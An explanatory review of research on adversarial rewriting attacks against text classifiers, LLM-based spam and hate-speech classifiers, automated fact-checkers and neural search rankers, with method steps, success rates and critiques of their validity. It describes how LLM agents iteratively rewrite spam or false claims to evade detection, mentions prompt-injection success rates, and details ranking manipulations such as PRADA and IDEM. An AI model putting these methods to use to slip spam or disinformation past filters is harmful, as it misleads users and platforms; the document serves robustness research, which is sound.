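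However, three annotators judged each of 200 successful rewrites of film reviews, and only 49.5% of the rewrites kept the original sentiment. If that share applies to the attack on BERT, the attack produced a valid adversarial example about 45% of the time, half the reported rate.

The same annotation gave Iyyer and colleagues' method a validity of 43%, far below the 77.1% in the original paper. The figures aren't directly comparable, because the two groups used different annotators and attacked different classifiers. Part of the gap may exist because Iyyer and colleagues attacked an older and less accurate network than BERT. A more accurate classifier is more often right when it changes its answer, so a larger share of the paraphrases that "fool" it should have really changed the meaning. If so, the method's validity falls as classifiers improve.

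### Asking a language model to do the rewriting

A large language model can rewrite a text from a written instruction, without special training. PromptAttack, a 2023 attack, gives the model fixed instructions, such as to add typos, replace words with synonyms or paraphrase the sentence. In *From Insight to Exploit*, Sultana, Rashid and colleagues (2025) tested the attack on GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B, prompted to act as classifiers, and found that it almost never worked.

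Their own attack, Dynamic Deceptor, tailors the instructions to each text. It uses one language model in several roles:

1. The model explains why the victim would give the text its label, for example because a message contains the phrase "free offer".
2. In a second role, it turns this explanation into instructions for a rewrite.
3. In a third role, it follows the instructions and writes a new version.
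4. In a fourth role, it scores how similar the new version is to the original, from 1 to 10. GPT-4o's rewrites needed at least 7 and Llama's at least 6.

The attack then checks the victim's label. If the victim still gives the right answer or the similarity is too low, the attack revises the instructions and tries again, for up to eight rounds. It needs only the final label, so it is decision-based. These are the success rates on texts that the victim had originally classified correctly:

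| Task | GPT-4o: Dynamic Deceptor | GPT-4o: PromptAttack | Llama-3-70B: Dynamic Deceptor | Llama-3-70B: PromptAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam text messages | 51.5% | 1.0% | 63.5% | 0% |
| Other spam | 47.4% | 0% | 61.3% | 0% |
| Hateful or offensive tweets | 96.8% | 0% | 98.9% | 1.1% |
| Toxic comments | 75.0% | 0% | 86.0% | 0% |
| False political statements | 65.5% | 1.2% | 100% | 0% |

These tests used the same model as attacker and victim. When GPT-4o attacked Llama-3-70B, the success rate ranged from 47.8% to 93.1%, so the attack doesn't require knowing which model is the target. Attacking with GPT-4o cost about seven cents per text.

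The highest success rates are the least convincing, because some rewrites changed the meaning of the text. One tweet used a sexist insult for a woman and rated her 6 out of 10. The attack's instructions were to remove any hateful or offensive language, and the rewrite said "this person is a 6". A classifier that no longer flags the tweet as offensive is arguably correct. Sultana and colleagues acknowledge that the rewritten tweets and comments often seemed less aggressive. In another example, a false statement that a US congressman was responsible for a loan guarantee became a statement that he had supported it, which could be true even though the original was false.

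The spam results are more worrying because a spammer wants a reply and hardly cares about the exact wording. One message told the reader to call a number for an important customer service announcement. The rewrite mentioned a change to a monthly subscription and politely asked the reader to call the same number. The subscription change wasn't in the original, but the rewrite would serve the spammer at least as well. Other rewrites replaced links and phone numbers with placeholders. A spammer could put the real ones back, but that might make the message look like spam again.

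Automatic similarity scores are a poor guide to which rewrites are valid. The sentence encoder that TextFooler uses gave the two versions of the spam message a similarity of only 0.29, but gave 0.82 to a pair of sentences that called a project "a complete success" and "a complete failure". GPT-4o correctly gave the second pair 1 out of 10, the lowest possible score. But language models also make mistakes as judges. In a simpler version of the attack, Llama-3-70B gave high scores to many rewrites that contained only fragments of the original.

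### A two-agent attack on fact-checkers

Bethany, Choo and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Adversarial Rewriting Exposes Architectural Vulnerabilities in Black-Box NLP Pipelines*, attacked systems that do more than classify a text. An automated fact-checker takes a claim, searches for evidence, compares the two and answers "true" or "false". Rewriting the claim can make the search miss the right evidence or make the model misjudge the evidence it finds. The attacker sees only the final answer and can't tell which step went wrong.

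The attack uses two agents, both running on GPT-4o. The Attacker Agent rewrites the claim. The Prompt Optimization Agent improves the Attacker Agent's instructions after each failure. An attack goes through these steps:

1. The Attacker Agent receives the claim and its current instructions, and writes a new version.
2. Two similarity measures compare the new version with the original. GPT-4o also judges whether the central assertion is the same, and the smaller GPT-4o-mini judges whether the text is grammatical and readable.
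3. The fact-checker labels the new version true or false.
4. If the new version passes every check and gets the wrong label, the attack stops. Otherwise the Prompt Optimization Agent reads the earlier attempts and their results, and writes new instructions.

From about the sixth attempt, the attack makes the Attacker Agent's output more random to produce more varied rewrites, and it stops after ten queries. In one run that Bethany and colleagues illustrate, the first rewrite differed too much from the original claim. The second passed the similarity checks, but the fact-checker still classified it correctly. The third caused the fact-checker to classify a false claim as true.

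They tested the attack on four fact-checkers with 500 statements that the website PolitiFact rated. The table compares the full attack with the Attacker Agent alone and with the best of four older attacks that change words or characters.

| Fact-checker | How it checks claims | Two agents | Attacker Agent alone | Best older attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verifact | Google search and GPT-4o-mini | 40.3% | 35.9% | 2.2% |
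| ICL | Google search and Qwen2-VL-72B | 30.4% | 20.1% | 3.9% |
| Perplexity Sonar | Live web search with Perplexity's own model | 20.0% | 14.6% | 1.2% |
| ClaimBuster | Keyword matching | 97.0% | 95.0% | 26.6% |

The second agent helped most against ICL, where it added about ten percentage points. Between 60% and 75% of successes came in the first four attempts. An attack took 45 to 90 seconds and cost 30 to 50 cents per claim, which anyone running a disinformation campaign could afford.

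The attack's 97% success rate against ClaimBuster means little, because this older system often answers that it doesn't have enough information, and Bethany and colleagues counted that as a wrong answer. A rewrite therefore succeeded even if it only stopped ClaimBuster from finding a match.

#### Was the comparison with word swaps fair?

Older attacks such as TextFooler need scores, which the fact-checkers don't provide, so Bethany and colleagues ran these attacks on a surrogate model, a RoBERTa classifier trained on political statements, and tried the resulting texts on the fact-checkers. They also limited these attacks to ten queries. TextFooler used an average of 166 queries per text on short film reviews, so ten is barely enough to find the important words in a sentence, let alone replace them.

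Bethany and colleagues recognise that the comparison is uneven. They argue that most of the advantage comes from rewriting whole sentences, based on the Attacker Agent's results without the second agent. But the Attacker Agent could also test its rewrites directly on the fact-checker, unlike the older attacks. A fairer test would have included one of the several word-swap attacks that need only a final label. The results show that word swaps developed on a different model in ten queries rarely fool these fact-checkers, but they don't establish that word swaps can't fool them.

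There is also no comparison with submitting the unedited claim ten times. Language models and live searches can give different answers to the same question, so some claims might have been mislabeled without any rewriting. The fact-checkers weren't very reliable even before the attack. About 85% of the statements in the dataset are false, so a program that always answered "false" would score about 85%. Perplexity Sonar scored 86.2%, Verifact 82.4% and ICL 71.2%.

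#### Did the claims stay the same?

The successful rewrites were 28% to 54% longer than the original claims and harder to read. They were also more predictable, with average perplexities of 73 to 111 compared with 207 for the originals, so they lack the strange wording that reveals a synonym swap.

But they also used more hedging words, such as "might", "reportedly" and "potentially", which can change whether a claim is true. "The senator reportedly took a bribe" is true if someone reported it, even if the senator is innocent. So a fact-checker that rates the hedged version differently may be right.

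Three people helped set the similarity thresholds by judging 200 pairs of original and rewritten claims, but nobody checked the rewrites that fooled the fact-checkers. GPT-4o wrote the rewrites and also judged whether each one kept the original claim's central assertion. The 20% to 40% success rates against the three modern systems are therefore best read as upper estimates for this attack on these claims. Bethany and colleagues ran each attack only once, so they don't know how much the rates would vary between runs.

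### Do newer models still fall for these attacks?

Large language models from 2024 resisted the simple edits researchers tried, but guided rewriting still fooled them some of the time. Much of the recent research tests older models, so it doesn't show whether newer ones resist these attacks. In a 2026 paper, Singh and colleagues used a genetic word-swap attack to cut BERT's accuracy from 84.2% to 19.5% on film reviews and from 95.1% to 73.2% on news items. BERT is now eight years old, and the other two networks they attacked have even older designs.

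Gidatkar, Ajao and Shardlow (2025), in *Differential Robustness in Transformer Language Models*, report that TextFooler and BERT-Attack never succeeded against two somewhat newer models, RoBERTa from 2019 and Flan-T5 from 2022. This is very weak evidence that newer models resist these attacks. The RoBERTa result comes from seven attacks, and the paper gives the model's original accuracy as 35% in one place and 20% in another. The BERT classifier they used for comparison was right only 48% of the time on a task with two possible answers, which is no better than guessing.

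The best evidence on word-level edits to larger models is PromptAttack's success rate of about 1% or less against GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B, even though Sultana and colleagues removed its limits on how much the text could change. But PromptAttack does not search as extensively as TextFooler. Sultana and colleagues point out that modern language models don't expose the scores that this kind of search needs. An attacker could search using labels alone, but neither they nor Bethany and colleagues tried this. GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B may be much harder to fool with synonyms than BERT, or it may just be harder to find the synonyms that fool them.

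A model that resists one attack can still be vulnerable to another. Sultana and colleagues also tried a prompt injection, which succeeded at most 5.8% of the time against GPT-4o but between 38% and 100% of the time against Llama-3-70B, depending on the task. Dynamic Deceptor, which gives the target model no instructions, fooled GPT-4o on about half of the spam.

Paraphrasing is not always better than a cruder edit. *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026) describes tests on a RoBERTa classifier trained to recognise machine-written text. When the language model Mistral-7B rewrote machine-written passages to sound more human, the classifier usually still gave them high scores. Paraphrasing is weak here because text rewritten by a language model is still machine-written. Replacing letters with lookalikes from other alphabets evaded the classifier in 41% of cases, although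 converting the lookalikes back to Latin letters cut this to 2%.

None of these experiments tested a leading model from 2026. GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B both came out in spring 2024, and GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2-VL-72B followed later that year. Bethany and colleagues say Perplexity Sonar performs about as well as GPT-4o-mini. Newer models may detect more of these tricks, but attackers can use newer models too. Sultana and colleagues expect their attack to improve as the models that do the rewriting improve, but they haven't tested whether it would improve faster than the classifiers.

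## What has to change when the target is a ranking instead of a label?

Much of a text attack on classifiers also works for rankings, including the synonym lists and the greedy search. The goal function has to change, because a document's rank depends on its competitors as well as its own text. The requirement that edits preserve meaning also has to change, because a better text may deserve a higher rank.

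### Three goals side by side

| System | Goal | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier | label(*x*′) ≠ label(*x*) | *x*′ keeps the meaning of *x* |
| Search ranking | Rank(*q*, *d*′) < Rank(*q*, *d*) | Sim(*d*, *d*′) ≥ ε |
| Recommender | maximise Eᵤ *f*(*P*′ᵤ,ᵢ) | the new title passes the attack's filters |

A prime marks the edited version. The second goal comes from Wu and colleagues. Rank(*q*, *d*) is the position of document *d* for query *q*, with 1 at the top, and ε is the lowest similarity to the original that the attacker accepts. The third goal comes from Zhang and colleagues. *P*′ᵤ,ᵢ is the text, including the edited title, that the recommender receives about user *u* and item *i*. The predicted preference is *f*, and Eᵤ is the average over users.

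Liu and colleagues' survey includes similarity in the attacker's goal, which is to maximise *K* − Rank(*q*, *d*′) + λ Sim(*d*, *d*′) for a list of *K* results. The attacker can therefore give up similarity in meaning for a higher rank. If λ is 1 and similarity runs from 0 to 1, gaining two places outweighs a complete loss of similarity. Requiring a fixed minimum similarity rules out that trade.

An attack on a two-label classifier succeeds once the text's score crosses a fixed threshold, usually 50%. A ranking has no such threshold, since a score of 1.75 may place a text first among weak competitors and last among strong ones. Competitors can also change their texts. *RLRF* (Mordo, Dekel and colleagues, 2025) models search as a repeated contest in which all publishers revise their pages at the same time, after seeing only the previous ranking. A page can lose its place in such a contest even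 if its own text stays the same.

An attack on a ranking can also succeed by degrees. The survey lists several measures of success, including the share of attacks that gain any places, the average number of places gained, and the share that reach the top *K*. A page that climbs from 90th to 85th counts as a success on the first measure, though hardly anyone will see it. *Certified Robustness to Word Substitution Ranking Attack for Neural Ranking Models* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) cites click rates of 36.4% for the first search result, 12.5% for the second and 2.2% for the tenth. At those rates, moving from second to first nearly triples a page's clicks.

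They therefore treat the top *K* as the boundary, and count a ranker as robust for a query if no edit can move a lower-ranked document into it. This makes the goal more like flipping a label, but the score an edited document needs still depends on the document in *K*th place.

Recommenders have no obvious boundary either, so Zhang and colleagues chose thresholds by hand. An attack on RecFormer counted as a success if it raised the exposure rate by five percentage points. For the other three recommenders, the predicted probability that a user would want the item had to rise by 0.15 or 0.3. The search stops when it reaches the threshold, so the results don't show how far a longer attack could have raised the item.

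### One edit has to work for many queries or users

A web page has the same text for every search, and a product has the same title for every shopper. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Topic-oriented Adversarial Attacks against Black-box Neural Ranking Models*, give the example of a shoe seller who wants to be found in searches for both "shoes for running" and "hiking shoe". A word that raises the seller's page in one search may lower it in the other. *A Multi-Agent Perspective on Modern Information Retrieval* (2025) notes that many attacks on rankings are designed for a single query.

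Liu and colleagues count an edit as successful for a group of queries if the document rises for at least a share α of them. An edit that raises the document for 14 of 20 queries succeeds at α = 0.7 but fails at α = 0.8. The other six queries don't affect the result, so the edit would succeed at 0.7 even if the document fell to the bottom for all six.

The average in the recommender goal has a different weakness, which is that it can rise without the item reaching any new users. Suppose an item needs a predicted preference of 0.6 to enter a user's top 50. Raising the prediction from 0.7 to 0.9 for half the users adds 0.1 to the average, but the item was already in their top 50. Raising it from 0.55 to 0.65 for half the users adds only 0.05, but the item enters the top 50 for all of them. The exposure rate avoids this problem, but Zhang and colleagues could measure it only for RecFormer, because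 the other three recommenders couldn't rank the whole catalogue.

### Turning a rank into a loss

A document's rank is one plus the number of competitors with higher scores. As the document's score rises, its rank changes only when the score passes a competitor's. The rank's gradient is zero between these changes, so an attacker can't use it to decide how to change the text.

Wu and colleagues' attack PRADA uses a substitute that changes gradually. To come first, the target's score *s*ₜ has to be higher than every competitor's score *s*꜀. The attacker asks for a little more than this, a lead of at least β over each competitor:

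*s*ₜ ≥ *s*꜀ + β

If the target falls short of this lead, the shortfall is β − *s*ₜ + *s*꜀. If it already has the lead, the shortfall is zero. Adding up the shortfalls gives the pairwise hinge loss:

*L* = Σ꜀ max(0, β − *s*ₜ + *s*꜀)

The margin β is usually 1. Each competitor ahead of the target then adds more than 1 to the loss, so the loss is at least the number of competitors ahead. A loss of zero means the target is first by at least the margin.

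Suppose three competitors score 2.1, 1.8 and 1.7, and the target scores 1.2. The table shows the loss before any edit and after edits that raise the target's score to 1.6 and 1.75.

| Target's score | Shortfall against 2.1 | Shortfall against 1.8 | Shortfall against 1.7 | Loss | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 5.0 | Fourth |
| 1.6 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 3.8 | Fourth |
| 1.75 | 1.35 | 1.05 | 0.95 | 3.35 | Third |

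Here every 0.1 added to the target's score cuts the loss by 0.3, whether or not its rank changes. With one query and fixed competitors, lowering the loss is the same as raising the target's score. The loss becomes more useful when an attacker sums it over several queries, because a query on which the target already leads by the full margin adds nothing, so the attack concentrates on the others.

### What the attacker learns from ranks alone

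The edit that brought the page's score to 1.6 closed four-fifths of the gap to third place, but the page stayed in fourth. An attacker who sees only ranks, not scores, can't distinguish this edit from one that had no effect.

This can make a greedy search throw away useful edits. Suppose one word swap raises the score by 0.4 and another by 0.15, and their effects add up. Together they would raise the target's score to 1.75 and move it to third place. But an attack that keeps a swap only if the rank improves, as PRADA does, would reject the first swap because a score of 1.6 leaves the rank unchanged. It would then try the second swap on the original text, reach only 1.35, and reject that swap too.

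Zhou, Wang and colleagues faced the same problem with image search in *Practical Relative Order Attack in Deep Ranking* (2021), where they altered a shopper's photo to make chosen products appear in a chosen order. They had no gradients or scores, could see only the top of the list, and had to limit their queries because a burst of them might look like an attack on the site. They scored each pair of products +1 if it was in the desired order and −1 if it was in the wrong order or either product was missing from the visible list, then averaged the scores. For the target's three pairings in the example, the average is −1 at both 1.2 and 1.6, and −1/3 at 1.75. This method still can't detect progress too small to change the target's place.

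A surrogate model trained on the victim's ranked lists can fill in these gaps by scoring every trial edit, so a change like the one from 1.2 to 1.6 can show up as progress. Wu and colleagues trained theirs to score the first document in each list above the other 99. *Towards Imperceptible Document Manipulations against Neural Ranking Models* (2023) describes training on pairs of documents, with the higher-ranked one treated as the better example. A list of 100 contains 4,950 such pairs, so this method can use far more of the information in the victim's rankings. But a ranked list doesn't show how far apart two documents' scores are, so the surrogate's score differences are only estimates. PRADA therefore checks each swap against the victim's real ranking.

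Mordo and colleagues get more information from ranks by comparing versions of the same page. In one of their methods, a language model writes several versions, the ranker sorts them, and the best and worst become a training example that teaches the model to write higher-ranking text. Ranking the 1.2 and 1.6 versions in the same list would show that the 1.6 version is better, even though both rank below all three competitors. This is easy in an experiment, but a real publisher would have to put several near-copies of a page online.

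### Which words to change, and what to change them to

TextFooler looks for words that support the correct label, because replacing them should weaken the model's confidence in it. Someone promoting a page wants to keep the words that help its rank and replace words where a substitute could help more. If deleting "conditioner" from a product title sharply lowers its rank for "conditioner for dry hair", the word's importance is a reason to keep it.

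PRADA measures a word's importance by how sensitive the hinge loss is to it:

*I*(*w*) = ‖∂*L*/∂*e*(*w*)‖²

Here *e*(*w*) is the word's embedding in the surrogate model, and the formula gives the squared length of the gradient. A large value means that a small change to the embedding would change the loss a lot, but it doesn't show which change would help. The attack then moves the embedding in the direction that lowers the loss and picks the synonym closest to its new position. If the attacker could see only ranks, deleting one word at a time would be a poor substitute for the gradient, because most deletions wouldn't change the page's rank.

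A word's importance also depends on the query and the ranker, so a seller with many target queries can't rely on importance scores from just one query. *One word at a time* (2020) describes attacks that push relevant documents down by changing a few words. On one dataset, one of these attacks changed words from the query in 65% of documents against a ranker called DRMM, but in only 2% against another called KNRM.

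When the target is a ranking, attackers can also copy wording from the top results, which *A Multi-Agent Perspective on Modern Information Retrieval* calls "mimicking the winner". A classifier's label gives them no such example. Attackers can also add text, as in one version of Liu and colleagues' topic attack, which puts a generated sentence at the start of the document.

The attack's search method can stay the same, but its results may go out of date as the search engine changes. Liu and colleagues simulated search engines that gained documents, lost documents or learned to demote pages that had risen suspiciously. After each change, they trained the existing surrogate a little further on the engine's new rankings instead of building a new one.

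### When a language model reads the whole list

The hinge loss assumes that editing the target does not change the competitors' scores. This holds for a pointwise ranker, which scores one document at a time. *InsertRank* (2025) distinguishes this from pairwise ranking, where the model compares two documents, and listwise ranking, where it takes in all the documents and outputs an order. TALLRec uses a language model but is pointwise, so the assumption still holds. The assumption fails for an LLM ranker that receives every listing in one prompt.

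*Contextual Relevance and Adaptive Sampling for LLM-Based Document Reranking* (Huang, Madala and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a question about the role of sea otters in kelp forests. One passage describes how sea urchins can destroy kelp forests but doesn't mention otters. A model may classify it as irrelevant on its own, but as relevant beside a passage explaining that otters keep urchin numbers down. So adding detail to one page could help a competing page rank higher.

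An edit could also lower a rival's score. Suppose that in the earlier example, the edit that raised the target's score to 1.6 also lowered the third competitor's from 1.7 to 1.5. The target would then rank third instead of fourth.

Huang and colleagues measured how much a model's judgement of a relevant document varied between trials. With ten documents in the prompt, about 45% of the variation came from context, compared with 25% with two. Document order accounted for 36 of those 45 points, and the choice of other documents for about nine. The rest of the variation was randomness in the model's output. These shares are rough because the causes overlap, but they suggest that rewording one listing would usually affect its rivals less than shuffling the list would.

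The order of documents in the prompt also affects which ones a system keeps. *Equal Ranking Quality, Different Decisions* (Frohmann, Alavi and colleagues, 2026) tested five models with nearly equal ranking quality that score several documents in one prompt. When the researchers shuffled the documents, the sets that passed a score threshold overlapped by only 0.66 to 0.84, where 1 would mean identical sets.

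Anyone testing an attack on an LLM ranker has to compare average results over many input orders, or a lucky shuffle may look like a successful edit. *Position Bias Undermines Preference Consistency in Listwise LLM-Based Reranking* (2026) uses a suitable measure, the share of shuffles in which one item ranks above another. If the target ranks above a rival in 30 of 100 shuffles before an edit and 45 of 100 after it, the edit has probably helped, even though the target still usually ranks below the rival. This measure gives an attacker finer feedback than a single rank, but it takes many more queries, and someone using a shopping assistant normally can't control the order of the listings it receives.

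### When is a higher rank a mistake?

An attack on a classifier is valid only if the correct label stays the same. For a ranking, the edited text has to describe the same item, and the item's true relevance to the query must not rise. The "Canny Table" title fails the first requirement because the toy is a tablet. A similarity score can't check the second, because adding "waterproof" to a listing for hiking boots barely changes the text but makes it a much better match for "waterproof boots".

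If a seller adds to a listing that a pair of boots is waterproof, and it is, the listing should rank higher because it now includes a fact that was missing. If the claim is false, the listing misleads shoppers, even though ranking it higher is a reasonable response to the text. Making the ranker less sensitive to wording wouldn't solve this, because someone has to check whether the boots are waterproof.

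Suppose the seller changes only "sturdy boots" to "robust boots" and the listing climbs from fourth to first. The two versions are equally relevant, so a consistent ranker would have put them in the same place. But if the boots were the best match all along, the edit corrected a mistake. The shopper is worse off only if the listing passes better ones, although rival sellers may lose sales either way.

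*Analyzing Adversarial Attacks on Sequence-to-Sequence Relevance Models* (2024) simulates two extremes. In the worst case for search quality, only irrelevant documents contain the attacks, and in the best case, only relevant ones do. Wu and colleagues' PRADA experiments are closer to the worst case. Most queries in their data have just one document marked as relevant, so the attack nearly always promotes a document without that mark. Some of those documents may still be useful, so not every promotion makes the results worse.

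Their work on certified robustness assumes that replacing words in a document with listed synonyms never changes its meaning, even in the hardest case, where the attacker can replace every word. This is a strong assumption, because raters in Hauser and colleagues' study rejected many synonym swaps. A ranker that reorders such documents may be responding to a real change in meaning.

Better writing can also justify a higher rank. In *White Hat Search Engine Optimization using Large Language Models*, Bardas, Mordo and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o revise documents to compete against students' documents in ranking contests. Judges found 80% of GPT-4o's documents relevant, compared with 64% to 66% of the students'. But these were different documents, so the comparison doesn't show that revising a document made it more relevant. In tests on data from an earlier contest, the revised documents scored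 only 0.57 to 0.62 for faithfulness to the originals, on a scale where an unchanged document scores 1. The revisions may have added both useful and invented material.

A more direct test would ask judges to rate how relevant either the old or the new text is to the query, without telling them whether it was edited. If the facts and the relevance ratings stay the same but the rank rises, the ranker has responded to something that shouldn't affect rank. This test doesn't determine whether a platform allows the edit.

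This test doesn't work for a page written from scratch to spread false information, because there is no original to compare it with. *Adversarial Attacks against Neural Ranking Models via In-Context Learning* (2025) studies such pages, which are fluent and on topic but false or misleading. A ranker can identify their topic correctly and still put them above accurate pages.

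## How far can word changes raise a document in search results?

Swapping words for synonyms usually moves a document up the search results, but in most tests it rarely moved one into the top ten. Adding a sentence about the query works far better, and so does simply pasting the query at the top of the page. All the tests described here used stored collections of web pages, not a live search engine.

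### How PRADA picks and tests synonyms

Researchers who build new attacks on rankings often compare them with PRADA, the synonym attack by Wu and colleagues. It attacked a version of BERT trained to score web pages against search queries. An older search method first picked 100 candidates for each query, and BERT put them in order. PRADA's surrogate starts as an ordinary copy of BERT and learns from the attacked model's ranked lists.

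PRADA uses the surrogate's gradient to select the 50 most important words in a long document, or the top 20 in a short passage, and to shift their embeddings in three rounds. It then swaps each word for the synonym closest to the shifted position. Synonyms must have a cosine similarity of at least 0.5 to the original word in the same kind of word embedding that TextFooler uses. After each swap, PRADA checks the victim's ranking and restores the old word unless the document has risen.

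These checks take one search per selected word, so at most 50 for a long document. That is easy in an experiment, but on a live search engine the attacker would have to republish the page and wait for the engine to index it again before each search.

In one example, the query was "government does do" and the target was a page of questions and answers about Japan's government. PRADA changed "today" to "currently" and "useful" to "helpful", which few readers would notice. It also turned "it awards the vote" into "he awards the vote". The page rose from 60th to 35th place, compared with 38th when a long stretch of it was overwritten with repeated query words.

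### What counted as success

Wu and colleagues tested PRADA on MS MARCO, a public collection of queries and web pages from Microsoft's Bing search engine. They used 200 queries with whole web documents and 200 with short passages. For each query they attacked nine documents, one ranked 11th to 20th, one ranked 21st to 30th, and so on up to 100th. The table shows how many documents rose and what share of the words each method changed.

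| Method | Long documents that rose | Words changed | Passages that rose | Words changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRADA | 96.7% | 4.0% | 91.4% | 7.8% |
| Repeating the query words | 93.1% | 12.8% | 99.5% | 24.0% |
| Copying words from higher-ranked documents | 70.9% | 12.9% | 59.9% | 24.3% |
| Replacing the opening with random words | 65.9% | 13.0% | 9.3% | 24.5% |

An attack counts as successful if it raises a document by even one place, so the success rates are less impressive than they look. Replacing the first 50 words of a long document with random words raised its ranking about two-thirds of the time. PRADA has a much higher success rate and makes fewer changes.

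PRADA was least successful at the two ends of the list, raising 84.5% of the documents that started in places 11 to 20 and 87.5% of those in places 91 to 100. Given the overall average, it must have raised nearly all the documents in between. Wu and colleagues suggest that the lowest documents may be too irrelevant to promote.

PRADA's main advantage over repeating the query is that its edits are harder to spot. An established spam detector flagged 81.0% to 99.4% of the documents with repeated query words, depending on how strict the threshold was, but only 7.1% to 19.2% of PRADA's. Wu and colleagues don't report how many unedited documents the detector flagged, so some of the PRADA documents it flagged may be false alarms. Three human judges thought that 85% of PRADA's documents were unaltered, compared with 88% of the originals and 6% of those with repeated words. The judges were less sure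 that the meaning had survived, giving PRADA an average of 1.37 on a scale where 1 meant partly preserved and 2 meant fully preserved.

### How much does the gradient help?

Wu and colleagues also removed parts of PRADA to see which ones mattered:

| Version | Long documents that rose | Passages that rose |
|---|---|---|
| Full attack | 96.7% | 91.4% |
| Random shift instead of a guided one | 94.7% | 90.2% |
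| Random choice of words to attack | 86.1% | 87.1% |
| Guided shift, no synonym list or rank check | 39.6% | 47.8% |
| Random shift, no synonym list or rank check | 5.8% | 10.6% |

Replacing the guided shift, the most elaborate part of the attack, with a random one made PRADA only two percentage points less effective on long documents. Removing the synonym list and the rank check weakened it far more. In that version, PRADA replaced each selected word with the word nearest to the shifted position and kept every change.

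That test removes both parts at once, so it can't separate their effects. The rank check probably matters more, because it discards every swap that doesn't help. An attack gets up to 50 attempts and succeeds if the document rises by even one place, so even badly chosen synonyms will usually include one that works.

The gradient matters much more when there is no rank check. In the last two rows, using the gradient raises the success rate on long documents from 5.8% to 39.6%. An attacker therefore relies much more on the surrogate when they can't test edits on the victim.

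### From a small rise to the top ten

Later experiments measured how often an attack gets a document into the top ten. *Towards Imperceptible Document Manipulations against Neural Ranking Models* tested attacks on MiniLM, a small relative of BERT, using 1,000 MS MARCO queries. For each query, MiniLM ranked 1,000 passages, and the attacks targeted five from places 51 to 100 and the five at the bottom. PRADA raised 77.9% of the first group, and the average gain was 23 places, but only 3.5% reached the top ten. Of the passages at the bottom, one in 5,000 reached the top ten.

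The same work introduced IDEM, which adds a sentence without changing the original words. IDEM uses BART, a language model that can fill in missing text. It gives BART the query, then the words "It is known that" followed by a blank, then the target passage. BART fills the blank with a sentence that links the query to the passage. IDEM collects up to 500 such sentences of at most 12 words and tries each one in every position in the passage. It then picks the version with the best combination of the surrogate's relevance score and a score for how well the sentence fits the surrounding text. Unlike PRADA, it never checks the result on the victim.

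The table compares IDEM with four other methods. Brittle-BERT adds up to 12 words or word fragments to the start of the passage, choosing them only to raise the passage's score. PAT does the same but also tries to keep the added text fluent. The good surrogate was trained on the victim's rankings for 6,837 queries, and the independent surrogate on a different public dataset, without access to the victim.

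| Attack | Top ten from places 51–100, good surrogate | Same, independent surrogate | Top ten from the bottom five, good surrogate | Same, independent surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRADA | 3.5% | 1.9% | 0.02% | 0% |
| PAT | 30.6% | 2.7% | 6.2% | 0% |
| Brittle-BERT | 81.3% | 43.4% | 61.5% | 17.7% |
| IDEM | 87.4% | 65.3% | 54.3% | 29.1% |
| Query pasted at the start | 86.9% | 86.9% | 47.8% | 47.8% |

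Pasting the query into the passage needs no surrogate, so its results are the same whichever surrogate the other attacks use. It did about as well as IDEM with the good surrogate and much better than every other attack with the independent one. The more elaborate attacks therefore add little over pasting the query if the goal is only to raise a passage.

They do make the edit harder to notice. For the passages ranked 51 to 100, average perplexity was 37 before any edit and 36 after IDEM's, compared with 45 after pasting in the query and 94 after PRADA's swaps. Two computer science students read a small sample of 32 passages from each method. They judged 69% of the unedited passages to be normal text, 64% of IDEM's, 45% of PRADA's and 36% of those with the query pasted in. PRADA did much worse here than in Wu and colleagues' own study, perhaps because a few odd synonyms stand out more in a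 short passage than in a long document.

Nobody rated whether IDEM's sentences made the passages more relevant, so some of its successes may be improvements.

### Mixing words, phrases and sentences

*Multi-granular Adversarial Attacks against Black-box Neural Ranking Models* (Liu, de Rijke and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that combines three sizes of edit in one document. It can swap single words as PRADA does, rewrite phrases of two to five words, and add new sentences of six to ten words, up to a total of 25 words. One neural network marks the places where an edit might help, and a second chooses which edit to make next.

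The two networks learn by reinforcement learning, trial and error in which a program receives a reward for each useful step. The reward is the gain in the surrogate's relevance score divided by the number of words in the edit, plus ChatGPT's ratings for fluency and similarity to the original. Dividing by the number of words keeps the attack from using all its allowed changes on sentences when a synonym would do.

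These are the results against BERT on 1,000 MS MARCO queries, with 100 documents in each list:

| Attack | Top ten from places 30–60 | Top ten from the bottom five |
|---|---|---|
| PRADA | 69.3% | 9.6% |
| Overwriting part of the text with query words | 84.3% | 23.6% |
| IDEM | 85.6% | 25.8% |
| Combined attack, one size of edit per document | 82.6% | 23.9% |
| Combined attack, sizes mixed freely | 90.2% | 36.9% |

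Mixing the sizes helped most with the lowest-ranked documents. When limited to one size per document, the attack did slightly worse than IDEM.

PRADA's 69.3% is far above the 3.5% in the IDEM tests. PRADA's documents started higher, had only 99 competitors instead of 999, and were whole web pages, which offer more words to swap. So synonyms alone may be enough for a page already fairly close to the top.

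However, the figures aren't quite consistent. Documents chosen evenly from places 30 to 60 start at 45th on average. If 90.2% of them end in the top ten but only 30.2% in the top five, the average gain can't be more than about 40 places, but the reported average is 42.2. In *Led to Mislead*, Bigdeli, Khosrojerdi and colleagues (2026) also say they couldn't reproduce the attack, because its code isn't public and the published description leaves out too much.

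### Training a language model to write the sentence

Bigdeli and colleagues built an attack called CRAFT, in which a large language model learns from the victim's rankings what kind of sentence works. They trained it like this:

1. The language model Qwen3-32B reads a query, a target passage and the five top-ranked passages, and writes candidate sentences. Each one has to include at least five key terms from the query and the top passages, or close equivalents, but it may not repeat the query or answer it.
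2. The attack inserts each sentence at different points in the passage and asks the victim for the new rank. If nothing reaches the top ten, the model sees its best attempts and tries again, for up to five rounds.
3. A second model, with 70 billion parameters, learns to imitate the most successful sentences.
4. That model then writes several sentences for each training passage. It learns to prefer the best one that reached the top ten over the best one that missed it.

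CRAFT adds a sentence of about 20 words or word fragments and leaves the rest of the passage unchanged. The sentence must not answer the query, a rule meant to keep the attack from making the passage useful. It also must not repeat the query, so it is less conspicuous than a pasted query.

The attacked model was again MiniLM, which ranked 1,000 candidates. The second set of queries comes from the 2019 round of TREC, a long-running series of search evaluations. EMPRA adds sentences whose embeddings it has moved towards the query, and AttChain uses a language model to rewrite the document in stages.

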